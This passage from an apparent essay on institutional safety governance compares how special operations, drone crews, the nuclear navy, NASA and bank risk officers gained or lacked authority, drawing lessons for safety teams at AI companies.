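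By 1988 the command's headquarters had 318 people. Special operations forces numbered 38,000 active and reserve troops and were due to reach 41,000. They had gained another Army Special Forces group, a battalion of Rangers and more SEALs. Much of this growth followed from spending that began in 1981, so the law did not cause all of it, but it probably made the gains harder to reverse. The community did not shrink again as it had after Vietnam. The attacks of September 2001 also helped prevent this by creating a steady demand for raids, including the one in which Navy SEALs killed Osama bin Laden in 2011.

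Members of Congress also pressed the Army and Air Force into opening a Center for Low-Intensity Conflict, which fared much worse than the new command. Doctrine writers began to classify tasks short of war as "military operations other than war" (MOOTW). Officers mocked the acronym, and Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as saying that "real men don't do Mootwah". The center had far less rank and budget than the new command to protect it from ridicule, and it closed.

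Congress's 1986 reform of special operations is the main counterexample to Rosen's view that outsiders cannot create a lasting community. He could reply that Congress protected something that already existed, which his theory allows. Special Forces were decades old by then, and a retired admiral had made much of the case for reform. But Rosen expects respected senior officers to lead the change, and here the most senior serving officers opposed it. Congress wrote the top post and the budget authority into law, so the services had to fill the post whether or not their promotion boards agreed.

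Congress achieved less outside the special operations community. Like the Army's pilots after 1926, special operators gained protected posts only in their own field. The command's General Lindsay corrected people who thought it would run wars. A law requiring an AI company to fund and staff its safety work might similarly preserve the team through a change of chief executive without giving it a say over releases.

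### Air Force drone crews

The Air Force's drones, which it calls remotely piloted aircraft, carry cameras and in some cases missiles over war zones, while their pilots sit at bases in the United States. The service had about 50 drone pilots in the 1990s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Unmanned Unmanned Slots*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted about 400 in 2008 and 1,350 in 2013. *Air Force Criticized for Mismanaging Drone Program* (2014) reports that by 2013 they were flying more than three times as many patrols as in 2007.

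Drone pilots' promotion prospects did not keep pace. An Air Force promotion board is a panel of senior officers that compares the records of everyone eligible for the next rank. GAO's *Actions Needed to Strengthen Management of Unmanned Aerial System Pilots* (2014) examined 24 boards held since 2006, covering promotion to major, lieutenant colonel and colonel. Drone pilots had lower promotion rates than pilots of manned aircraft on 21 of them. They had the lowest rate of any career field on nine boards and ranked in the top half on only three.

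Part of the explanation is who became a drone pilot. Until 2010 the Air Force borrowed all its drone pilots from manned aircraft, and squadron commanders chose whom to send. Officials told GAO that most commanders sent their less skilled pilots and less competent officers. Drone pilots then worked so many hours that they had little time for the residential staff courses and advanced degrees that went with promotion. Both problems were probably self-reinforcing, because ambitious pilots who saw the results would try to avoid the posting.

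Leaders did try to improve drone pilots' promotion prospects. From 2008 the Secretary of the Air Force instructed every officer promotion board to consider the strategic effect of drone pilots' work and to allow for their unusual careers. In 2012 the service reserved 46 places on residential courses for drone pilots competing to become majors. Congress then used the defence act for fiscal 2013 to demand an explanation of their persistently lower promotion rates and a plan to raise them, according to UAS Vision's *The Glass Ceiling for Remotely Piloted Aircraft*.

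In 2010, the Air Force created a separate career field for officers trained to fly only drones. GAO's *Air Force Pilot Promotion Rates Have Increased* (2019) gives later promotion rates. The table shows the percentage of eligible majors promoted to lieutenant colonel. It starts in 2009 because very few drone pilots were eligible at most earlier promotion boards.

| Year | Drone pilots | Fighter pilots | Mobility (transport and tanker) pilots |
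|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 47 | 81 | 72 |
| 2010 | 44 | 84 | 78 |
| 2011 | 48 | 78 | 71 |
| 2012 | 56 | 85 | 79 |
| 2013 | 76 | 83 | 72 |
| 2014 | 68 | 78 | 73 |
| 2015 | 76 | 85 | 67 |
| 2016 | 78 | 87 | 72 |
| 2017 | 75 | 83 | 72 |

The Secretary's instructions to value drone work cannot alone explain the jump in 2013, because every board had received them throughout this period. From 2009 to 2012, drone pilots' promotion rate still averaged about 49 per cent, against 82 per cent for fighter pilots. The instructions did little while drone pilots came before the boards with weaker records.

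Air Force officials credited the improvement to the new career field, which they said brought in more competitive candidates. This is doubtful for the most senior of these promotions, because an officer normally needs about fifteen years to become a lieutenant colonel, and nobody who entered the field as a recruit in 2010 could have been a candidate in 2013. The stronger candidates were more likely experienced pilots who had moved permanently from manned aircraft. These pilots made up 40 per cent of drone pilots by the end of 2013. GAO had recommended that the Air Force measure how being a drone pilot affected promotion, which could have tested this explanation, but the Air Force never did.

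Drone pilots' parity in promotion ended below the rank of colonel. In 2016 one of the five eligible drone pilots became a colonel, compared with 32 of the 51 eligible fighter pilots. A single year's figures for such small groups are weak evidence, but the rates differed notably throughout 2013 to 2017. Drone pilots also had fewer of the headquarters jobs that prepare officers for senior command. In fiscal 2018 the Air Force had 83 staff posts that required a drone pilot and 330 that required a fighter pilot. These posts made up about 3 per cent of its total requirement for drone pilots and 8 per cent of its total requirement for fighter pilots. Officials said drone pilots had fewer such posts because the field was new.

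Drones changed how the United States fights even though the people flying them had low status. This fits poorly with a theory that ties innovation to promotion, but Rosen's argument about careers concerns peacetime, and drone use grew during two wars. Commanders in Iraq and Afghanistan wanted the aircraft, and the Pentagon ordered the Air Force to supply enough crews for 65 round-the-clock patrols.

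Drone crews had little influence on the decisions that affected them. GAO found that the Air Force was operating below its own target for pilots per patrol, which its officials already thought was too low. Air Force guidance warned that such shortages reduce combat capability and flight safety. The service had not used direct feedback from drone pilots to work out how to recruit, train and keep them. After the shortage became public, it provided another $3 billion for people and aircraft, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. An AI company could likewise hire more model testers for every release without giving them any more say in its decisions.

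### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new command for drones and robots across all the services. A four-star officer would lead it, and it would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) attributes the decision to a purchasing system that cannot keep up with the technology. Each service will also set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

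*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page memo of 30 November that gives the clearest account of the plan. The team building the command was to direct the services on robotics career fields by 4 December and confer with Congress about the command's legal powers by the end of the month. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. Owen West, a former Marine and Goldman Sachs energy trader, runs the project with Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted SEAL. Both report directly to Hegseth.

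The planners have therefore taken up the question of careers within months, whereas the Air Force flew drones for well over a decade before it created a career field for their pilots. Vincent reports that the command is seeking authority over purchasing and other "service-like authorities", but gives no budget figure. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but if legislation does not come, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already holds. A later secretary could take those powers back, while the budget and rank that Congress gave special operations by law were much harder to remove.

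The first four-star commander will almost certainly come from outside the new career fields. An officer who joined the Air Force's drone field when it opened in 2010 has about sixteen years of service, roughly enough to be a lieutenant colonel. For years to come, the senior officers on the services' promotion boards will also come from other specialties.

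## Safety authority in the nuclear navy and at NASA

The main objection to the military comparison is that a safety team at an AI company often wants the company to wait or to drop a product, whereas naval aviators wanted to sink fleets from the air and commanders wanted drone crews to fly ever more patrols. This matters for careers because when a safety engineer is right, the only visible result may be a late launch, and the managers who wanted to launch sooner may influence the engineer's next promotion.

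The US Navy made preventing accidents part of how officers reach senior rank, most fully in its nuclear reactor program. NASA, the American space agency, gave its safety staff offices and titles and had them sign the launch papers, but it still lost two space shuttles with their crews. The investigators of the second loss compared the two institutions in detail.

### Naval Reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint office of the Navy and the Department of Energy, is responsible for warship reactors from research and design through testing, training and operation to disposal (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, *Report Volume I*, 2003, chapter 7). Crews run the reactors day to day, but a separate division of the office sets the limits they must work within.

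Hyman Rickover, a Navy engineer, built the office from the late 1940s and led it until 1982. Unlike Moffett, he had little standing with the officers who ran the service. Selection boards twice passed him over for rear admiral, and he reached that rank in 1953 only after senators intervened. Much of his power came from controlling who could join the nuclear programme. He interviewed officer candidates himself and turned many away. Those he accepted studied reactor engineering in a classroom, then practised on a working reactor ashore before joining a ship.

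As nuclear submarines replaced diesel ones, nuclear training became a condition of commanding a submarine. Even a naval pilot must now complete it before commanding one of the Navy's aircraft carriers, all of which run on reactors. This partly answers the objection about careers. The Navy badly wants reactors, and caution is part of operating them, so officers can rise to command by operating them well and don't have to build a career on refusing things.

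President Reagan wrote the arrangement into an executive order on 1 February 1982, as Rickover was leaving. The order (Reagan Library, 1982) requires the director to have experience in naval nuclear propulsion and sets an eight-year term. A naval officer who takes the job is nominated for four-star admiral. The President must approve the choice, and the Secretaries of the Navy and Energy must both agree to end the term early. The U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* also gives the director direct access to the Secretary of Energy.

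A later president can normally cancel an executive order, but Congress provided that this one stays in force "until changed by law" and re-enacted that wording in December 2025, according to the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025). A director who serves eight years will outlast most of the officials who might want to compromise on safety. The job also attracts officers from the top of the operating fleet. Seapower's *Flag Officer Announcement* (2023) shows that William Houston was commanding the Navy's submarine forces when he was nominated that May. The equivalent in an AI company would be a head of model training who saw the top safety job as a promotion.

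By 2003 the Navy had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. The board that investigated the Columbia accident credited the Navy program's habits as well as its structure. Leaders at Naval Reactors ask for minority opinions, and if nobody dissents they expect management to supply the criticism. The office records the reasons for every technical requirement. Since 1996 it had taught more than 5,000 people the lessons of the Challenger shuttle accident, while NASA had not used any of its past accidents to train new engineers.

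### Submarine safety after Thresher

The Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is a closer model for a company because it divides authority between several offices. It covers only watertightness and a submarine's ability to recover from flooding. The Navy created it after USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard.

Nobody knows exactly why Thresher sank, but Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, told Congress that the Navy believes at least one pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. During the submarine's last stay in a shipyard, inspectors used a new ultrasonic method to test 145 of the roughly 3,000 joints of this kind, on condition that the tests did not delay the vessel. Fourteen per cent of those tested were below standard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 may have been. A safety team at an AI company is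 in much the same position if it may test a model only until its launch date.

The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive, and each one stayed under restrictions until independent reviewers recertified it. The Navy accepted a less capable fleet in the middle of the Cold War for the sake of safety.

A submarine now needs certification before its sea trials. The programme manager, who answers for cost and schedule, collects the evidence and presents it to a certifying official, who for a new submarine is the executive in charge of the Navy's submarine programmes. Two other people must be present and agree. One represents the technical authority, the engineers who own the safety requirements and decide on exceptions. The other comes from the safety and quality office, which audits the work. Any of the participants can stop the process until someone resolves the problem.

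The builder also carries the burden of proof, so an engineer who objects to a weld does not have to show that it will fail. If the shipyard has no proper record of the weld, the official has no basis for certifying it, even if the weld is good.

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat, about one every three years. In the next forty years it lost only USS Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Clarke Orzalli, a retired admiral who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee, counted no losses of certified submarines in the programme's first fifty years. The contrast probably overstates the programme's effect. Thresher was the first nuclear submarine the Navy lost, so the other fifteen were older types, and better designs would have prevented some later losses anyway.

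The right to stop certification was not enough to maintain standards. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that people had become complacent because of past success and had begun to treat standards as goals. The Navy had made the safety and quality office independent in September 1985, and the office's audits helped expose the decline.

In 1998, facing an ageing workforce and continuing cuts, Sullivan's command defined new engineering career paths and hired more than 1,000 engineers, for a net gain of 300. Sullivan, then head of the technical authority, still told Congress that he worried about having enough people to check submarine work. In 2005 he rose to lead the whole command, which designs, builds and maintains the Navy's ships.

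### Shuttle safety staff before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA, because earlier inquiries had repeatedly called for one.

After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, Congress made NASA open separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they checked. After Challenger was lost in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety chief with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the post but did not give it that authority. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office) found that the safety offices at NASA's field centres still drew most of their money from the activities they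 oversaw. It recommended central funding, which NASA had not introduced by Columbia's final flight in 2003.

By then the shuttle programme bought safety services from the field centres, so it decided how much scrutiny it received and paid the people who scrutinised it. The programme manager had a safety staff of one. At Johnson Space Center in Houston, a single official held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and had to assess his own activities independently. The board wrote that after years of staff cuts and outsourcing, "careers in safety have lost organizational prestige". The chapter gives no promotion or pay figures, so this claim rests on the judgement of well-informed investigators.

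The safety staff had formal blocking power. NASA told the board that any employee could halt an operation, and the headquarters safety office signed the certificate of flight readiness. But that office could not do its own detailed analysis. Its staff could either accept the programme's engineering work or try to win an argument against it in meetings where the other side almost always had more information. An AI safety team that depends on the product group for compute would face the same choice, even if the company required its signature.

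During Columbia's last flight, engineers studying the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the damage was dangerous without images that might have shown it. They relied on a computer model designed for debris 400 times smaller than the foam. The safety staff in the relevant meetings said little. Under the approach of SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, the managers would have had to show that the wing was sound.

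The board concluded that organisations which handle dangerous technology well give their technical and safety engineers a voice equal to the programme managers' and independent of it. Board member Stephen Turcotte said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", the aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported. However, the board weakened the comparison by choosing its three model organisations because they had largely avoided accidents, without looking for others with the same structure that had failed. NASA's safety staff also lacked money, prestige and authority, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

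### The technical authority NASA built

The board recommended a technical engineering authority that headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would decide what counted as an anomaly, verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, and have sole power to grant waivers, which are exceptions to a safety requirement. The shuttle had 4,222 components listed as critical because their failure could destroy it, and 3,233 of them flew under waivers. More than a third of those waivers had gone ten years without review.

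The Columbia Accident Investigation Board predicted that people inside NASA would resist the changes it recommended. But in its follow-up review, *Organizational Structure*, NASA accepted that its safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

NASA first copied the Navy's system of warrants, which give named engineers formal authority over a technical field. It soon replaced this with three lines of technical authority, for engineering, safety and health, which are separate from the programme's reporting line. People in these lines work with programme staff, but their pay comes from other budgets. If one of them disagrees with a programme manager, the dispute can go up both lines as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency.

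In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, the former astronaut Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had fixed a remaining problem with foam on its fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two recorded their objection but did not appeal, and Discovery flew in July and returned safely. Its return does not prove Griffin right, because many earlier shuttle flights had also survived foam strikes.

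The objectors had enough rank to force the head of the agency to decide openly, which the safety staff of 2003 never managed. They could not block the decision, and it did not change. Objecting did not end Scolese's career. He became NASA's associate administrator in 2007 and its acting head in 2009. NASA still appoints people with high standing to engineering posts. In October 2026, it named Christina Koch, an engineer and astronaut who had flown on Artemis II, acting deputy chief engineer (NASA, 2026).

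### The Starliner flight of 2024

Boeing's Starliner capsule was a harder test, because Boeing owned it and NASA only bought flights. In June 2024, five thrusters failed as Starliner approached the International Space Station with two astronauts aboard, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier flights, which carried no crew, and NASA had accepted the risk without resolving the cause.

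In February 2026, NASA published an investigation of Boeing's Starliner capsule, based partly on 66 interviews. The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes its findings. Some staff felt that they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. One compared holding an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill". NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman said that witnesses routinely believed managers in the crew programme could succeed only if Starliner launched. If they were right, a safety objection threatened those managers' careers. Aerospace America reports that NASA's wish to have two companies able to carry its crews also sometimes overrode technical concerns.

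The crew programme kept control partly because nobody declared a mishap or a serious close call during the flight. Doing so would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Former astronaut Charlie Precourt said that for an excessive period "risk ownership and the decision-making authority were unclear". He sits on the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire. NASA took 21 months to classify the flight as a serious mishap, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The Columbia board had wanted the technical authority to decide what was an anomaly.

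NASA did choose caution in the most important decision, sending Starliner home empty in September 2024 and returning the astronauts six months later in a SpaceX capsule. Another thruster failed on Starliner's way down, leaving only one backup, and losing that backup would have killed a crew. The failure supports NASA's decision, but how far the technical authorities were responsible for that decision is uncertain, because the SpaceX capsule made it much easier to refuse to fly the astronauts home on Starliner.

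The advisory panel's verdicts changed over time. Tribou's *Watchdog panel’s annual NASA safety report reveals new Boeing Starliner issue* says the panel commended NASA's handling of Starliner in its review of 2024. In 1996 it had similarly approved the shuttle's main operating contract, which later reviewers found had weakened safety oversight. NASA reports that the panel listed technical authority among the sources of the agency's biggest challenges in its review of 2025. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* adds that the panel thought commercial service contracts blurred responsibility for safety.

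NASA also has fewer people to do the checking. GAO found that NASA lost about 4,000 civil servants in 2025, nearly 22 per cent of the total, and that 25 of 36 projects reported effects from the losses. If the technical authorities lose the engineers who can test a contractor's figures, they will be in nearly the same position as the shuttle's safety staff in 2003.

### Whether the Navy is too easy a case

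Sullivan told Congress that training and qualifications in the submarine community were uniform because it had "a single mission or product line". It also has one customer, decades of experience with its technology and no commercial rival. AI developers release new models every few months, sell them to the public and compete for the same buyers. On this view, an AI company cannot give its safety engineers as much power as the Navy does.

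The lack of a commercial rival explains less than it seems to. The shuttle had no competitor for carrying American astronauts, yet NASA let schedule and budget pressure weaken its safety staff. The Navy was racing the Soviet Union, and the limited inspection of Thresher's joints shows that its shipyards were under deadline pressure too.

A more important difference is that the Navy is the only customer for its submarines. It pays for a late submarine and loses the crew if one sinks, so the same institution suffers from both delays and accidents. An AI company loses revenue when it delays a model, but much of the harm from a dangerous model may fall on other people. Its executives therefore have less reason to give anyone the authority that the Navy gave its engineers, unless a law or a court makes the company pay for that harm.

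The most serious difference from AI companies is technical maturity. However, Rickover's first reactors were new technology, so strict control does not have to wait until a technology matures. The Columbia board also cited the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. Launches it had checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent of commercial launches. Differences between the rockets may explain part of the gap, but independent checking seems to have helped even though rocketry was clearly not a settled technology.

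Reactor and rocket engineers could define a sound joint or a safe temperature and test for it, but AI researchers have no agreed test that shows a model is safe in general. A technical authority in an AI company would therefore have few firm requirements to set and enforce. SUBSAFE avoids a similar difficulty by covering only flooding and leaving fires, weapons and reactors to other programmes. An AI company could start with a similarly narrow risk that it can already measure, such as users talking a model out of its refusals. The safety team would set the limit, and only that team could grant exceptions. The product group would have to prove that the model met the limit.

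## Chief risk officers in banks

Researchers can measure the status of safety staff more easily in banks than in the Navy or NASA. There are hundreds of banks, listed ones publish their accounts and their top executives' pay, and the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 hit them at the same time. By then, most large American banks had a chief risk officer, the executive responsible for measuring and limiting risk across the whole bank. Economists and sociologists have asked whether banks whose risk officers were well paid or highly placed lost less money in the crisis.

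A chief risk officer's job resembles running a safety team at an AI company, because the people it restrains bring in the money. Traders earn bonuses on this year's profits, and some profitable trades carry a small chance of a ruinous loss. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) point out in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* that deposit insurance and the expectation of a government rescue give a bank's creditors little reason to object to such trades. They also consider whether banks appoint risk managers merely to satisfy regulators and leave the real power with the trading desks.

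### Pay as a measure of power

*Financial regulation and securitization* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2009) studied subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit records, when many lenders sold their loans to investors. A lender that will soon sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay it. Outsiders cannot directly observe a risk manager's power, so the study measured it by the manager's share of the top five executives' total pay, which listed American companies must publish. Lenders with more powerful risk managers by this measure had lower default rates on the mortgages they made.

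Keys and colleagues concluded that strong risk departments partly offset the temptation to lend carelessly. They also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans, so outside supervision is unlikely to explain why lenders with strong risk departments made better ones.

Related work by the same team compared borrowers just above a credit score of 620, whose loans were easier to sell, with borrowers just below it. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) argue that the evidence contradicts the theory behind this comparison. The Keys team replied that Bubb and Kaufman had mixed two different kinds of loan sale. The dispute is about whether selling loans made lenders careless. It does not challenge the link between risk managers' pay and defaults, but it casts some doubt on the explanation for that link.

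Ellul and Yerramilli used a slightly different ratio. They divided the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, by the chief executive's total pay. The table shows both measures for an invented bank.

| Made-up figures | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive's total pay | $10m | $6m |
| Total pay of three other top executives | $13m | $13m |
| Chief risk officer's total pay | $2m | $2m |
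| Chief risk officer's pay without shares and options | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Risk officer's share of the top five's pay (Keys and colleagues) | 8% | 9.5% |
| Risk officer's pay relative to the chief executive's (Ellul and Yerramilli) | 15% | 25% |

In the second year, the chief executive received a smaller share award, and the risk officer appeared more powerful on both measures even though the job had not changed.

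The second ratio has a bigger weakness, because most of its values are based on another executive's pay. A bank discloses the risk officer's pay only if the risk officer is among its five best-paid executives, which was true in 20.5 per cent of the yearly observations. For other risk officers, Ellul and Yerramilli took the ratio for the fifth-highest-paid executive and subtracted one percentage point. If that executive's ratio was 16 per cent, they recorded 15 per cent for the risk officer, whose real figure might have been 5 per cent. They argue that this makes low-status risk officers look stronger than they were, and so makes a benefit harder to find.

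### An index of strength at 72 banks

Ellul and Yerramilli combined the pay ratio with five other items into an index of the strength of a bank's risk management. Three of the five also concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive officer, and whether he or she is among the five best-paid executives. The other two are whether the board committee that oversees risk has at least one independent director who has worked in banking or finance, and whether it meets more often than the average committee. They set the weights using principal component analysis, which finds the combination that best captures how the six items vary together.

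The sample covers 72 listed bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks), which held 78 per cent of American banking assets in 2007. Risk officers gained much status between 1994 and 2009. In 1994, 40 per cent of the companies had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. The proportion with a risk officer among the five best-paid executives rose from 11.1 per cent in 1994 to 43.5 per cent in 2009.

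The main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. This fall averaged 4.7 per cent across the sample. From 1995 to 2010, a bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index (roughly the gap between a mid-ranked bank and one in the top sixth) had 5.4 per cent lower tail risk the following year. That would reduce the average fall on those days from 4.7 to about 4.4 per cent. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself in other years, the reduction in tail risk was 13.2 per cent.

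During the crisis, banks that had scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns, and a score one standard deviation higher went with 10.6 per cent lower tail risk. In ordinary years, however, banks with high scores had no better share returns, so a chief risk officer who needed shareholders' support before the crisis would have had little evidence to offer them.

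It is less clear which decisions produced these differences in results. The obvious candidate is buying mortgage-backed securities without a government-linked guarantee, which were at the centre of the crisis. Banks with a strong index at first seemed to hold fewer of these securities, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very large holdings of the biggest banks. They also found no link between the index and derivatives trading.

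They also tried to separate the risk officer's standing from the board's oversight. During the crisis, higher profits were linked mainly to the pay ratio, but lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were linked mainly to an experienced and active board committee. When they compared each bank with itself over the longer period, neither part alone was significantly linked to tail risk. The index is therefore better evidence that risk management as a whole matters than that the risk officer's rank does.

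### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A risk officer who reports to the chief executive may have to criticise the growth plans of the person who sets their pay. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether banks performed better when the risk officer reported to the board instead. They recorded how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 and measured their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

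After allowing for size, capital and other differences, banks whose risk officer reported to the board had returns about 24 percentage points higher than banks with no risk officer reporting to either the board or the chief executive, while banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive had returns about 28 points lower than that same group. Profits on shareholders' equity followed the same pattern. These differences are very large, given that the average bank in this part of the study lost 26 per cent.

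These results rest on very few banks. Only 85 of the 372, mostly larger ones, disclosed enough about reporting lines. Seven of those had a risk officer who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The other 72 were a mixed group in which some had no risk officer and others had one who reported to somebody else. It is hard to believe that reporting lines made a 50-point difference to share returns, and with groups this small, two or three unusual banks could account for much of the result.

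The other measures of status did not help. Banks that put the risk officer on their executive board, as many advisers recommended, had no better returns than the rest. Banks with a risk committee had worse returns, though each extra meeting a year was associated with better ones. On Aebi and colleagues' main estimates, a committee had to meet six or seven times a year for its bank's returns to match those of a bank without one, and the average committee met about four times. The most likely explanation is that committees that seldom meet exist mainly for show.

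Aebi and colleagues found that banks with more former bankers and insurers on the full board did no better, and in some of their tests did worse. This is also hard to square with Ellul and Yerramilli's index, which scores banks higher for financial experience on the risk committee. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards pushed banks to maximise shareholders' returns before the crisis and that the risks turned out badly. A director who understands complex trades may be as likely to encourage them as to stop them.

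### Risk officers and the growth of derivatives

In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Dobbin reached nearly the opposite conclusion about chief risk officers. Banks that appointed one went on to make more use of new and risky derivatives. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a group of loans, and banks can use them to insure themselves against a loss or to gamble. The study covered 1995 to 2010, and its sample was the 157 largest American banks, according to Ncontracts' *3 Reasons Chief Risk Officers Fail* (2017).

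The sociologists give two explanations. The first is that risk officers had their own agenda of earning the highest return for a given amount of risk. In a release from the American Sociological Association, Pernell says that they "rebranded themselves" and worked to shrink the financial cushions that banks kept for safety, because a wide margin for error did not serve shareholders. They used derivatives to bring a bank's risk up to the permitted limit. The second explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel free to be less careful afterwards. Once a bank had a risk officer, its other managers could relax.

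This is a serious problem for the idea that safety improves when safety specialists gain status. In Rosen's account of the armed forces, specialists keep their new way of working and the promotion system changes to reward it, whereas risk specialists in banks changed their work to gain standing. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (2016), an earlier version of the study, describes them as seeking a role in managing shareholder value. Hickson and colleagues' theory of departmental power would also predict this, because the uncertainty that worried bank executives most was about profit. A head of safety at an AI company could similarly win a place in release decisions by finding ways to launch sooner.

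Risk officers do not all work the same way. Mikes, a Harvard Business School researcher, found that some risk departments are enthusiastic about measurement, while others distrust the numbers and give executives scenarios and expert opinion instead. Some risk experts also try to limit their own authority.

Derivatives are an imperfect measure of risk too, because a bank may hold them as insurance. Ellul and Yerramilli also found that banks with large derivatives operations had stronger risk functions, but they interpreted this as riskier banks building the controls they needed. The two teams may be describing the same banks and disagreeing about whether the large derivatives operations or the stronger risk functions came first.

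### Cautious banks and strong risk officers

All of these comparisons are hard to interpret, since the directors of a cautious bank may want both a well-paid risk officer and careful lending. If so, giving the risk officer at a reckless bank a large pay rise might change nothing. The same problem arises with AI companies, because a founder who already worries about dangerous models may both give the safety team high status and make cautious decisions.

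There is some evidence that banks' attitudes to risk persist. Ellul and Yerramilli found that the banks whose shares fell hardest during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the next decade than others of similar size, and did not strengthen them any faster. Aebi and colleagues found that banks that did badly in 1998 tended to do badly again ten years later. In a 2015 review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul linked the benefits of risk management to a compatible business model and culture.

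The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Banks tended to score higher on the index if they had less capital or if their chief executives gained from volatile share prices. If dangerous banks hire strong risk officers, a simple comparison will make good risk officers look useless or even harmful. This could explain part of the derivatives finding, since a bank planning to expand in derivatives has a reason to appoint a risk officer first.

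Keys and colleagues looked for differences in how easily lenders could sell loans, where those differences did not result from the lenders' own choices. This helps show the effect of selling loans, but it does not isolate the effect of well-paid risk managers, because lenders did not hire them at random. Aebi and colleagues measured each bank's organisation before the crisis, so the losses cannot have caused it, and their result on reporting lines held when they accounted for performance in 1998. They acknowledge that they could not rule out some other trait that explained both a bank's reporting lines and its results in the crisis.

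Ellul and Yerramilli did the most to test whether stronger risk management itself reduces risk. Comparing a bank with itself over time rules out the effect of any constant temperament, but not the possibility that new leaders cut risk and promoted the risk officer in the same year. To address this, they predicted each bank's risk management index from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. Those banks' reforms should affect a bank's later losses only by influencing its own risk management. A higher index was still linked to lower tail risk.

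That assumption is open to question. Ellul and Yerramilli think a 1999 law that loosened restrictions on banks' business may have caused part of the increase in those years. The law could also have directly changed the risks that large banks took, whatever their risk officers did. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that shifts in a bank's appetite for risk cannot explain all of their result, which seems fair.

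### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the crisis, came closer to an experiment because some banks already met its requirements and others had to change. Passed in July 2010, it required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to see how the requirements affected bank risk.

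The researchers first compared the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks that already complied. Both groups faced the Act's other rules, such as new stress tests, so the effects of those rules should largely cancel out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that daily swings in share prices shrank from 3 to 2 per cent in both groups. The fall in risk could not then be attributed to the new risk officers. The researchers also compared banks just above each size limit with otherwise similar banks just below it, to which the law did not apply.

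Neither method showed that a risk committee or a chief risk officer reduced risk, and one gave weak evidence that appointing a risk officer increased it. Risk did fall markedly after the Act, apparently for other reasons. Banks also wrote more about risk, using the word 170 times in the average annual report in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

This is the best available evidence on cause, but it concerns only whether a bank had a risk officer. The Act required risk officers to have relevant experience and to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether the officers met these requirements, so they counted anyone with "risk" in their title. The banks also had no risk officer until the law required one, which suggests that many of them did not want to listen to one. Laws that make somebody responsible for AI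 risk could likewise lead companies to appoint people they do not want to listen to.

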